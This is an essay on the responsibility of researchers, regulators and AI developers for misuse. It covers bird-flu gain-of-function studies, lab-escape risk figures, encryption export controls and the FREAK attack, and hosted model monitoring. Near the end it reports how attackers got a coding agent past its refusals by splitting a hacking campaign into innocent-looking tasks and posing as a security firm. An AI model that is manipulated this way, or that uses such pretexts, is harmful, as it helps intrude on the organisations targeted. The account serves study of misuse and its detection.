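In its widest sense, "gain of function" covers any experiment that gives an organism a new ability, which molecular biologists do routinely to learn how genes work. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) explains that the term has also come to mean a much riskier group of experiments, which deliberately make a pathogen deadlier, more contagious or able to infect new hosts. The controversy is about these riskier experiments, whose defenders hope to learn which natural strains threaten people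 so that health officials can watch for them and prepare vaccines.

### Two papers on bird flu

In the early 2000s the H5N1 strain of bird flu killed more than 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, but it rarely passed from person to person. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread easily between people. Each team produced an altered virus that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-ins for people in flu research. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) helped fund both teams.

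Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and the teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. At this stage, according to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, the papers came before the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government. That December, NIH (2011) announced that the board wanted the journals to publish the general conclusions without "the methodological and other details that could enable replication" by people who meant harm. The request was not binding, and board members told CIDRAP that it was the first of its kind (*US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*).

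Publishing the research with some details left out was the middle option that Miller and Selgelid had suggested, but nobody had a secure way to send those details to the health officials and scientists who had good reason to see them. Meanwhile, flu researchers agreed to a voluntary 60-day pause on gain-of-function experiments, which lasted more than eight months.

By the end of March 2012, the board had changed its mind. It now had revised papers, unpublished data and a classified security briefing, the sort of information the editor of the mousepox paper had lacked. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that members voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's after some corrections.

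The majority thought the papers wouldn't help anyone do harm in the near future, because neither altered virus seemed both highly lethal and contagious through the air. They also thought the results could help officials recognise dangerous strains, and that withholding them might damage cooperation with other countries. The minority believed that Fouchier's virus might be as harmful as the natural one, and that his paper would be immediately useful to an attacker. They doubted that health officials could do much with the results soon. Both papers came out in 2012.

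The board's members seem to have disagreed mostly about facts and forecasts. Their stated standard was to support publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to cause a serious threat soon, or the danger was too great for any benefit to justify. When 18 well-briefed people split two to one on how that standard applies, it would be harsh to blame a scientist who accepted the majority's verdict, even if the minority was right.

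The timing of the review is easier to criticise, and the board did so itself. It wanted scientists and funders to deal with dual-use problems early in a project rather than when a manuscript was ready for publication. By the time the board met, the viruses existed and a conference audience had heard the main result.

### How likely is an escape?

The best-known estimate of the danger comes from *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), by the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby. US records showed four infections caught at work in high-containment laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2 per cent a year for each laboratory. From models, they estimated a 5 to 60 per cent chance that a worker infected with a contagious new flu would start an uncontrolled outbreak. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01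 to 0.1 per cent chance that one laboratory causes a pandemic in a given year.

Past flu pandemics infected between 24 and 38 per cent of the world's population. If the new virus killed between 1 and 60 per cent of the people it infected, the expected toll would be between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths for every year that one laboratory did this work. (The paper puts the death toll of the mildest pandemic at 2 million, but its own figures multiply out to about 17 million, which is roughly what an expected toll of 2,000 requires.)

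Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, used the same US records and concluded that his own facility, where ten people had access, would cause an infection that spread to others less than once in 33 billion years. His estimate of the risk is about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. The difference comes from seven adjustments that multiply together.

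| Fouchier's reason | Lowers the risk by a factor of | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| None of the recorded infections involved a virus, and he counts per worker | 14 | US records, 2004–2010 |
| His facility has extra containment | 10 | His assumption |
| Staff have had a matching vaccine | 3 | Studies of ordinary flu vaccines |
| Staff take antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 | Studies of early treatment |
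| Vaccinated and treated people give off less virus | 100 | His assumption, citing several studies |
| Quarantine leaves one contact at most, instead of about 100 | 100 | His facility's policy |
| The virus has adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | His assumption |

The three largest round numbers, 10, 100 and 100, multiply to 100,000. Without them, Fouchier's estimate of 33 billion years would fall to 330,000 years.

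In their *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby dispute every row. Even with no events observed in 2,044 laboratory-years, the true rate could be as high as three in 2,044, or about 0.15 per cent, which is close to their original estimate. They call the factor of 10 arbitrary, and think vaccines and drugs would cut the amount of virus an infected person gives off by a factor of 5 to 8, not 100. They add that quarantine works only if somebody notices the infection.

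The best point made by critics of gain-of-function research is about human error. In 2014, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention accidentally sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory three times, believing it was safe. Sealed cabinets and vaccinated staff in the first laboratory don't protect the people who open the package in another building.

Lipsitch and Inglesby point out that any very small estimate also has to allow for the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong. If there is a 1 per cent chance that Fouchier has made a serious mistake and that the true risk is 0.01 per cent a year, the bottom of his critics' range, then the overall risk is at least one in a million a year, more than 30,000 times his figure.

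NIH paid a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, $1.1 million for an independent assessment, which ran to 1,001 pages according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that Gryphon estimated a 0.002 to 0.1 per cent chance per year that an accident in this research in the United States would cause a pandemic. That is lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, which was for a single laboratory, but even the bottom of the range means one such pandemic every 50,000 years on average.

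Small yearly risks also add up across laboratories. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* counts 14 laboratories working in 2017 on bird flu viruses modified to spread between mammals. If each had a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of starting a pandemic each year, the chance of at least one pandemic in 20 years would be 3 to 24 per cent.

Fouchier replies that nature is a far greater danger, because it has produced a flu pandemic about every 30 years. This resembles a developer's argument that criminals have plenty of other tools. The natural danger is a good reason to study flu, but laboratories add to it, and somebody still has to justify the added risk.

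Fouchier had once called his creation "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", but his last adjustment implies that the experiment was less useful as well as less dangerous. Its purpose was to learn which viruses threaten people, and it serves that purpose less well if results in ferrets are a poor guide to what happens in people. AI companies face the same difficulty when they tell customers that a model is highly capable and regulators that it would hardly help a criminal.

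### Accidents and misuse

All these figures are about accidents. Lipsitch and Inglesby treat misuse separately and give no number for it. They want experts to estimate the risk that someone steals the virus and the risk that someone recreates it from a published paper. The second estimate would have to cover future attackers as well as present ones, since nobody can withdraw a published method.

Gryphon assessed misuse and concluded that it was about as serious a risk as accidents. That comparison deserves less confidence than the accident figures, because researchers can calculate accident rates from records, whereas *Gain-of-Function Research* notes that the risk of misuse is especially hard to estimate because malevolent people are unpredictable.

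The two dangers also raise different questions about blame. If a worker accidentally carries the virus home and people die, the laboratory can't point to a wrongdoer's free choice to excuse itself. If a thief takes the virus, the laboratory is much like the department that let young offenders wreck yachts, because preventing theft is part of its job. If a stranger recreates the virus from a paper, the authors and editors supplied the means, but it is disputed whether the stranger's free choice reduces their responsibility.

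Accidents and misuse also call for different precautions. Of Fouchier's seven reasons, only the last would hinder an attacker who had read his paper. A laboratory could therefore have an excellent safety record and still be careless about misuse. The critics' expected death tolls do not apply to misuse of AI models, because the critics calculated them starting from the rate at which laboratory workers fall ill.

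### From a pause to a ban

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza or the SARS and MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. The pause affected 18 of the more than 250 NIH-funded projects on these viruses. Lipsitch and Inglesby supported the pause as a way to allow time for a proper assessment, and said that some of the work might deserve to resume. In 2017 the White House issued guidance on how departments should review proposals for such experiments before funding them.

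A 2024 policy combined the separate rules for dual-use research and for enhanced pathogens. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 the day before (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, 2025). The order halted federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to replace the 2024 policy.

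In October 2024, Gillum and colleagues held a two-day meeting of 45 biosafety officers, researchers and other specialists. Participants supported the aims of the 2024 policy but found its wording so unclear that two universities could apply the same rule in opposite ways. One participant said that staff "literally don't know how to apply this".

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026), is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. It bars federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes resemble the Fink Report's experiments of concern, but they also include recreating an extinct pathogen. Research that might lead to one of them can receive funding only after an independent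 body has checked that it won't fall under the ban. The policy also bars funding for life sciences research in countries the government considers a threat.

Under the policy, several parties have to answer for the same experiment.

| Party | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Investigators | Decide whether the work falls under the ban and attest to it in writing; keep checking; if it may have crossed the line, stop and report within 24 hours |
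| Institutions | Have an official certify applications under penalty of law; set up a review panel of at least five experts; train staff every year |
| Funding agencies | Check the attestations; send doubtful projects to the independent body |
| Journals | None, though editors "could consider" stricter review |

A scientist who fails to recognise and report dangerous results, even unexpected ones, can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the government may treat one employee's violation as the institution's.

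Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports critics' fears that the ban will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some supporters of tighter regulation think the policy's vague wording could make the rules harder to follow. The concern about wording seems reasonable, because much depends on whether a risk is "substantial", and reviewers are asked in a footnote to weigh the benefits for vaccines and drugs, although the policy's opening section presents the banned work as too risky in any circumstance.

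The ban also covers only federally funded research. Institutions that receive federal money for life sciences research must report privately funded work of this kind each year, but those that receive none are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar checks. The policy acknowledges that stopping all such research would need a new law.

The policy mentions AI briefly. Its rules apply if researchers plan to make a pathogen they designed on a computer. Purely computational work stays eligible for funding, even if it produces software that designs new pathogens, unless a foreign entity of concern takes part. The White House will set up a group to monitor the field. The government has placed the duty on whoever makes the pathogen, not on the toolmaker, as Howard recommends for AI. But the policy covers government spending, so developers can't infer from it that they have no moral duty.

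### Who could foresee it, and who could stop it?

The mousepox researchers could say that their result surprised them, but the bird flu teams could not. Fouchier and Kawaoka set out to discover whether the virus could spread between mammals, and could therefore foresee what they might create and why others might want it. On Forge's wide view, they would have had to answer for misuse even though they intended only to protect people. NIH could also foresee the result, because it had agreed to fund the research.

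The power to prevent misuse shrank at each stage. NIH could have refused to fund the research, and the scientists could have chosen a safer experiment. *Science* and *Nature* could only withhold details of viruses that already existed, and after publication nobody could do much. Because the journals had the least control, it makes sense that the 2026 policy requires so little of them. But an editor who holds a dangerous manuscript still has a duty, because withholding a method can stop readers from copying it even if the result is known.

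The rules address the problem of many hands in the way Thompson recommends, by giving named people particular tasks before anything goes wrong. An investigator who signs a false statement can't later say that checking was someone else's job. But a long chain of signatures can have the opposite effect if each person relies on the next to catch mistakes. The policy guards against this by letting the independent body audit up to a quarter of the statements in which investigators say their work isn't dangerous.

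### What a model developer could borrow

The most useful lesson for AI is the timing of the bird flu review. A developer that first considers misuse when the weights are ready to publish repeats the mistake of 2011, although unlike Fouchier it may still be able to add refusals. It would do better to ask before training which abilities it is about to create, and again whenever tests reveal an unexpected one. The duty to stop and report within 24 hours would be easy to apply to AI. An engineer who finds that a model can help with a serious attack could be required to pause the work and tell a named official, rather than a manager with a financial stake in the launch.

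Developers could also borrow the critics' way of measuring benefits. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, appeal to the Nuremberg Code, a statement of research ethics that allows an experiment that endangers life only if its benefits outweigh the risk and could not be obtained more safely. Lipsitch and Inglesby compare the research with other uses of the same money. A developer would then have to compare publishing its weights with the safest form of release that offers similar benefits, rather than with having no model. The comparison can favour the riskier option. Virologists say that harmless substitutes often fail to show how a dangerous virus behaves, and similarly, some uses of a model require a copy of the weights.

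The dispute over lab escapes is a good argument for outside assessors. Two careful parties started from the same records and reached risk estimates that differed by a factor of 40 million, and the lower estimate came from the scientist whose work was at stake. He needn't have been dishonest, because there is some case for each of his assumptions. A developer that judges its own safeguards has just as many chances to choose the numbers that suit it.

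A ban on particular results is harder to apply to general-purpose models. Reviewers can compare a flu experiment with a list of seven outcomes, but a general-purpose model has too many uses to list. They could test it for the few abilities that might cause a catastrophe, but they couldn't forbid it to write a convincing message from a relative without also forbidding it to write ordinary letters. The 2014 pause left more than nine in ten of the relevant NIH projects unaffected, whereas blocking a general-purpose model would stop all of its good uses.

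The American rules also rely on the threat of losing federal funding, which has little force against AI companies. A university laboratory that loses this funding for five years may have to close, but a developer funded by investors and customers would be little affected. A review of AI models would therefore need to be enforced by law or rely on companies agreeing to be bound by the result.

According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter in June 2026 calling for compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, because AI may help people overcome the gaps in knowledge that have kept biological weapons out of their reach. Screening is worthwhile whatever developers do, since it could also catch an attacker who used no AI. But developers who warn that their own products may remove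 a barrier can't later claim they didn't foresee it, and they are still obliged to take whatever precautions they can themselves.

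## What does the dispute over exporting encryption show?

During the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and tried to keep it from spreading abroad. The dispute over this policy resembles the one over AI models more closely than the dispute over altered flu viruses does, because the software had many honest users and nobody could recall a published copy. Almost everyone who goes online uses encryption, including criminals and spies, while hardly anyone outside a laboratory has a use for an altered flu virus.

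An encryption program scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret string of digits, can read it. Encryption also lets a website prove its identity and lets people check that nobody has altered a message. Until the 1970s, mostly governments and armies used it. American law classed strong encryption as a munition that nobody could export without a licence. *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), an opinion by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, quotes a State Department official's reasons for the restriction. The official said that American agencies depended on reading foreign messages, and that the spread of encryption would help foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers hide theirs.

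### Zimmermann and PGP

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP. According to Cooper (2001), in *Crypto doesn't kill--people do*, Zimmermann sent the first release to a couple of friends in June 1991, and they uploaded it to the internet. Before long there were versions for nearly every kind of computer. US Customs took an interest soon after the second release in September 1992. eWeek's *PGP Creator Zimmermann Moves On* (2001) describes a three-year investigation into whether he had broken the export laws. Prosecutors dropped it in 1996 without charging him. In a letter for PGP's tenth anniversary, Zimmermann (2001) wrote that the investigators had helped make the program popular.

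The attacks of 11 September came three months after that letter. McCullagh (2001), in *PGP author Phil Zimmermann under fire for terrorist crypto use?*, reposted a Washington Post story that described Zimmermann as "overwhelmed with feelings of guilt". Zimmermann (2001), in *No Regrets About Developing PGP*, denied this three days later and wrote that he had "no regrets about developing PGP". He said he had cried over the attacks, as everyone had. He felt bad that terrorists might use PGP, but he thought its value to human rights around the world outweighed this.

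He admitted that PGP might help terrorists and argued that it did more good than harm. Uniacke and Forge ask for this kind of justification from anyone who foresees misuse. He could also have said that the terrorists had acted freely, which is the point of Cooper's title, or that they could have found another program, but he used neither excuse. His mixture of regret and a clear conscience fits Grodzinsky and colleagues' programmer, who may rightly regret a harm without being to blame for it.

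Zimmermann also pointed out that the White House, the intelligence agencies, Congress, the courts, industry and universities had argued about encryption throughout the 1990s, with terrorism as one of the main issues, and had decided in its favour over the FBI's objections. This is a good defence of the policy of 2001, but not of his 1991 release, which he made without asking anybody and before most of that debate. A developer that publishes first and points to a later public debate is similarly relying on luck, since the debate could have gone the other way and the copies would still be in circulation.

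### Is code speech?

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, sought permission to publish. According to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, he submitted an encryption method named Snuffle to the State Department in June 1992. Officials told him it was a munition and he needed a licence to export the program, a set of instructions in English and even his academic paper. He sued in 1995, and a few months later officials dropped the licence requirement for the paper.

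Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly to protest the export rules, which covered encryption but not one-way hash functions. These functions turn a text into a short string of characters from which nobody can work out the original. Bernstein thought the distinction absurd, because one could easily build an encryption system around a hash function. His program showed how in less than four printed pages, but it left out the hash function, so it couldn't encrypt anything by itself. Any list of dangerous software has this problem, since people can often assemble a forbidden item from permitted parts.

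Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code, the text that programmers write, is speech. The government then moved the licensing of nonmilitary encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which wrote new rules. Patel found both the old and the new rules unconstitutional, and in May 1999 two of the three judges on an appeal panel agreed with her about the new ones. They objected mainly to the unlimited discretion the rules gave officials. The Commerce Department could refuse a licence whenever it thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. It had 90 days to decide, but no deadline applied once it referred a case to the President, and applicants couldn't challenge a refusal in court.

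According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the court withdrew the judgment to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules again before the rehearing. The new rules, issued in January 2000, exempted publicly available encryption source code. Within four years, the government had gone from licensing strong encryption as a munition to letting people post its source code online. Patel ruled in 2003 that Bernstein no longer had standing to sue. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) accuses the government of easing its rules whenever judges seemed about to strike them down.

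Bernstein gives a developer only weak grounds for defending the publication of a model's weights as free speech. The judges protected source code because programmers read it and use it to exchange ideas. They expressed no opinion on object code, the version a computer runs, and a model's weights are much more like object code, since nobody learns anything by reading them. A right to publish without a licence also doesn't make publishing blameless. A newspaper may be free to print the home address of a woman hiding from a violent husband, but it would still be wrong to do so.

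The judges' complaints are more useful as advice to anyone who wants to require developers to get approval before a release. Reviewers would need published criteria, a firm deadline and a court that could overrule them.

### The cost of weak encryption

Companies could comply with the rules by supplying weaker encryption abroad. The designers of the system that protects web traffic therefore included "export-grade" options with 512-bit keys, short enough that they expected the National Security Agency, but no one else, to be able to break them. After the government relaxed the rules, many server operators left these options switched on so that old software would still work.

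In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. When a browser contacts a secure website, it lists the kinds of encryption it can use, and the site picks one. An attacker between the two, for instance on a café's wireless network, could change the list to request export-grade encryption. The site would reply with a 512-bit key, which many browsers accepted because of a bug, although they had never asked for it. The attacker could then break the key and read or change what passed between the browser and the site. Adrian (2016), in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, put the cost of breaking one such key at about $100.

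Logjam, which researchers disclosed that May, is a similar attack on another method of agreeing keys, but it exploits a flaw in the standard itself. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) report in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that after a week of computing on one widely used 512-bit number, they could break a connection that relied on it in about a minute. Of the vulnerable servers, 82 per cent relied on that number.

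Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), a University of Michigan team, tracked FREAK by scanning the internet daily for servers that still accepted the weak options. The table shows their results beside those for Logjam.

| Secure web servers | FREAK, 3 March 2015 | FREAK, a week later | Logjam, early 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% | 3.4% |
| At the million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.5% | 8.4% |
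| All | 26.3% | 11.8% | Not measured |

The first row covers about 14 million servers, so FREAK put roughly 5 million of them at risk. Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2015) lists the websites of the NSA and the White House among those vulnerable, along with the page where the FBI collected tips from the public. The weakness came from a policy meant to help the NSA read other people's messages.

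These figures show how many servers were open to attack, but nobody knows how many people lost anything. FREAK also worked only against browsers with the bug. Still, the weak options proved dangerous in every form. A third attack, DROWN, used export-grade options in an even older system, and Adrian reports that a third of all secure web servers were vulnerable when researchers announced the attack in March 2016.

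He concludes that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted its rules before the designers drafted the system in the mid-1990s. That seems right, but other people also contributed. Programmers wrote the browser bug, and operators left an obsolete option running for 15 years. The government is therefore one contributor to a problem of many hands. Its officials supplied a weakness that criminals could use, much as a developer supplies an ability. They could foresee that computers would get faster and that 512-bit keys would one day be cheap to break, though perhaps not that so many servers would still accept them in 2015. If a later wrongdoer's free choice doesn't automatically clear a developer of responsibility, the same is true for a regulator.

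The repair was also uneven. Most of the vulnerable sites in the first row belonged to a few companies that deliver web pages on behalf of others, and when those companies switched the option off, the share of vulnerable sites fell by more than four fifths in a week. The popular domains had many separate owners and barely improved. It makes sense to expect the most from the few organisations that can fix a problem for everybody, even if they had little to do with causing it.

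### The case for the agencies

The agencies' worry was reasonable. Intercepted messages have decided battles and exposed plots, and police officers who obtain a warrant to read a suspect's email learn nothing from it if they can't decrypt it. This harm is also harder to measure than the number of vulnerable servers, because nobody can count the attacks that officers would have prevented by reading more messages. A comparison that includes only measured harms will therefore favour encryption.

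FREAK shows that deliberately weak encryption is dangerous, but this doesn't refute the agencies either. Adrian grants that weak encryption isn't the same as a back door, meaning a hidden means of access for the authorities, and one could imagine a back door that only a judge could open. He replies that cryptography is fragile enough already. This is a prediction, though FREAK and Logjam support it. Zimmermann made the same prediction in 2001, when he told The Register that back doors would be "worse than futile" (*Zimmermann defends strong crypto against govt assault*).

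A large intelligence agency also has other ways to read encrypted traffic. Adrian and colleagues, who discovered the Logjam flaw, estimated that special hardware costing about $13 million could prepare an attack on one 1024-bit number in a year. Breaking the most common of these numbers would have let an eavesdropper read traffic to 66 per cent of one widespread type of private network. The American programme that includes the NSA had a budget of $10.5 billion in 2012, and the researchers thought leaked documents were consistent with the agency having done this. That weakens the case for keeping everybody's encryption poor to help spies, but it doesn't help a local police force, which has no such budget and must do without the messages it can't read.

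### Was it right to release PGP?

Like the developer in the fraud case, Zimmermann could foresee that his program would be misused but not any particular misuse, and he lost control of it almost at once. He has nothing to answer for if responsibility stops at the last free act, but under the wider accounts he must justify releasing the program, and three features of encryption help him do so.

Zimmermann had no safer way to provide PGP's benefits. An encryption program treats a love letter and a bomb plot alike, as the memory software in Wolf and colleagues' example does, so he couldn't have designed PGP to refuse terrorists. He could only have made it weaker for everyone or built in a back door. Douglas's search for a middle option fails here because these options expose the honest users the program is supposed to protect.

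Encryption also prevents a great deal of harm. A dissident whose messages the police can't read may stay out of prison, and a shopper's encrypted card number is harder to steal. PGP could therefore pass even Forge's strict test, which counts only the prevention of harm as a benefit.

Encryption software and general-purpose models also differ in the kind of help they give criminals. PGP could hide a fraudster's messages to his accomplices, but it couldn't write the lies he sent his victims, as a general-purpose model can. Hiding messages can contribute seriously to a crime, particularly a terrorist plot, but writing the lies does more of the criminal's work.

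Strong encryption was available outside the United States, but this helped Zimmermann less than one might expect. The foreign supply bears on how much good the controls could do, as it does when any supplier says that someone else would have provided the same thing. Yet the Ninth Circuit noted that the Commerce Department's rules allowed the export of ordinary software that foreigners could already get, and made no such exception for encryption. Officials had some reason for this, since most people, including careless criminals, use whatever comes with the products they buy. Strong encryption in every American product would therefore have hidden far more than a specialist program that few people installed. But this also means the controls fell mainly on ordinary users, since a determined terrorist could install PGP.

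Zimmermann's defence applies to a model developer only where trained refusals fail, because where they work, the developer has a middle option that Zimmermann lacked.

### Rogaway against neutrality

Zimmermann was a campaigner who knew that his work was political. Most academic cryptographers regard their field as a set of mathematical puzzles, according to Phillip Rogaway, a cryptographer at the University of California, Davis, in *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2015). He wrote the essay after Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 how much ordinary communication the NSA collected. Rogaway thinks his colleagues are wrong, because cryptography "configures who can do what, from what" and so shifts power between people whether or not its inventors care.

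Rogaway distinguishes two ways in which scientists are political. Some campaign openly, as Bertrand Russell did against nuclear weapons. Others change who has power as a by-product of technical work, as the physicists who built the bomb would have done even if they had never voiced an opinion. He holds that scientists, both as individuals and as members of a profession, have a duty to promote the social good as well as avoid harm. He blames technological optimism for the neglect of this duty. People who believe that every invention makes life better have no need to choose between inventions, and can suppose that their only moral duty is to do the work well.

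Rogaway's evidence includes the problems that cryptographers chose to study. In the early 1980s, two papers of similar influence appeared. One gave a mathematical account of secure encryption, and the other proposed a scheme for hiding who emails whom. He compared the ten most cited papers that built on each and found that the two groups had no journal or conference in common. The mathematical account shaped academic cryptography, while work on the private email scheme continued mostly elsewhere. He rejects the explanation that private email was too hard to study rigorously, because researchers later did so. This suggests that researchers in a field can collectively make a moral choice without noticing, though one pair of papers can't show why the two lines of work separated.

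The argument is strong against people who say they only make tools. The deepfake programmers who compared themselves to paint manufacturers would have to say whom their software helped and whom it hurt. But Rogaway's premise that cryptography shifts power doesn't by itself lead to his conclusion that cryptographers should work against mass surveillance. An NSA mathematician who believes surveillance saves lives could accept the premise and try to shift power the other way. Rogaway also admits that it can be impossible to foresee whether people will use a line of work for good or ill.

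Rogaway's positive duty is more demanding than Forge's two tiers, which only encourage scientists to prevent harm. It could also lead a developer to think that a good enough mission makes up for some careless releases. His advice that scientists decide what to work on without giving too much weight to their own interests reduces this risk slightly.

### Exporting model weights

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department extended export controls to AI models for the first time. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, unless the weights were public. No model with public weights was then known to have used that much computation. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, days before most of it was due to apply, saying that it would burden companies and stifle innovation.

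In the 1990s, officials counted posting a program on the internet as exporting it. Their successors wrote a rule that exempted published model weights, so a company would have needed permission to send its weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them for the whole world. The exemption looks perverse as a way to prevent misuse, but it makes more sense as a way to keep the strongest secret models from rival states, since guarding what anyone can download is pointless. Even so, the rule would have favored publication, which is harder to undo than sending weights to one customer.

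It would probably have done less damage than the encryption rules, because foreign customers in 2025 could have gone on using a closed model through its developer's servers, whereas foreign buyers of American software in the 1990s often got versions with weak encryption. But it never took effect, so nobody can say how much harm it would have done. The harm from export-grade encryption became clear only after 15 years.

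### Withholding an attack

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses promptly to the US government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and decided not to publish their methods or say exactly when they found them. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the announcement as an attempt to calm fears after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets.

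Both companies thus withheld the means of attack while urging everyone to adopt a better defence, whereas the export rules had restricted the defence. Four months earlier, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two other attacks in detail, one on a proposed method for digital signatures and one on a reduced version of a common cipher. Neither affected any system in use. Together, the two decisions suggest a sensible rule of publishing an attack unless people still depend on what it breaks.

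How long to withhold an attack method depends on how quickly people can fix the weakness. Publishing the FREAK attack did a lot of good because operators only needed to switch off an old option, and millions of servers were safe within a week. Replacing the internet's cryptography takes much longer. The two companies expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and most organisations have fewer engineers. Full publication now would give attackers months to use the method.

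The companies can't expect to keep the secret for long. Two of them found such weaknesses independently, which makes it likely that a third will, and Anthropic points out that American laboratories aren't the only ones. The chance that someone else will find them anyway is a reason to warn defenders quickly, but not to release the method. The announcement itself has a drawback, because it tells rivals that there is something to find. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) took the announcement as a strong sign that no collapse was imminent, but outsiders have to trust the companies and the government about that.

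Telling the government first was reasonable, since it can warn the operators of sensitive networks. But the government also has its own interests. The agencies that wanted weak encryption abroad in the 1990s now know of weaknesses that others haven't repaired, and could exploit them until they are. The government's public call for a faster move to the new standards is some evidence that it puts defence first.

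Keeping the method secret would achieve little if a customer could ask a model to rediscover it. The two companies therefore say in their joint statement that they are tightening the safeguards on the models they sell and those they keep in-house, so that none of them will help anyone devise such attacks. Zimmermann couldn't have done this with PGP, and neither company could do it with a model whose weights it had already published.

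## What does a developer owe when it can watch and stop its users?

Anthropic and OpenAI could still change what their models would help with because both companies had kept the weights. Hosted access also lets a developer see how each customer uses the model, close accounts and report customers to the police. A developer with these powers can't easily claim it didn't know about misuse or couldn't have stopped it.

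Suppose the developer in the running example had never published its weights, so that the fraudster had to open an account. The model would then write each message on the developer's servers as the fraudster requested it. A shopkeeper who sells a burglar a crowbar has no further part in the burglary once the burglar leaves the shop. The hosted developer is more like a locksmith who goes along to the house and opens each door the burglar points to, because it helps with every message and can stop at any time.

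The developer can also see patterns across an account's requests. One request for a message telling a mother that her child has lost their phone could come from the child, but hundreds from one account are very unlikely to come from anyone honest. If the developer closed the account after 50 of the thousand victims had paid, the fraudster would have $25,000 instead of $500,000, unless they continued with another company's model.

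It is less clear when a developer knows about a misuse. An unread conversation on its servers is a bit like the contents of a safe-deposit box, which the bank doesn't know. Once an automated system has flagged the conversation and an employee has read it, the company does know, like the shopkeeper who has heard the burglar's plans. But if a developer's duties began only when an employee read a conversation, it could avoid them by reading none, as the leader of the deepfake project tried to do with his crash reports. Lepora and Goodin would call that culpable ignorance. The developer therefore owes possible victims some effort to find out about misuse, though how much is disputed.

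### A hacking campaign and a school shooting

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that monitoring its users had uncovered a hacking campaign. In mid-September it noticed suspicious activity and traced it to a group that it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. In the ten days after it detected the activity, the company banned accounts as it found them, alerted affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

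The attackers had got past the model's refusals by splitting the operation into small, innocent-looking tasks and telling the model that it was helping a security firm test its defences. Each request was ambiguous on its own, but monitoring caught the attack because the whole series made its purpose clear. Anthropic had a reason to present itself as vigilant, and it admitted that some break-ins happened before it detected the group. Its blame for those break-ins depends on whether a reasonable effort would have caught the group sooner. Once it knew about the attack, it did nearly everything it could.

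OpenAI's part in the Tumbler Ridge shooting is harder to judge. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old attacked a secondary school in the British Columbia town. The Government of British Columbia (2026) counts eight people killed and 27 wounded. Two of the dead were the attacker's mother and half-brother, killed at home before the school attack (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

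In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI vice-president O'Leary (2026) explained that an automated system had detected the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, eight months before the attack. Human reviewers read the conversations, and the company closed the account. The reviewers considered telling the police but did not, because they found no "credible and imminent planning". The attacker later used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public.

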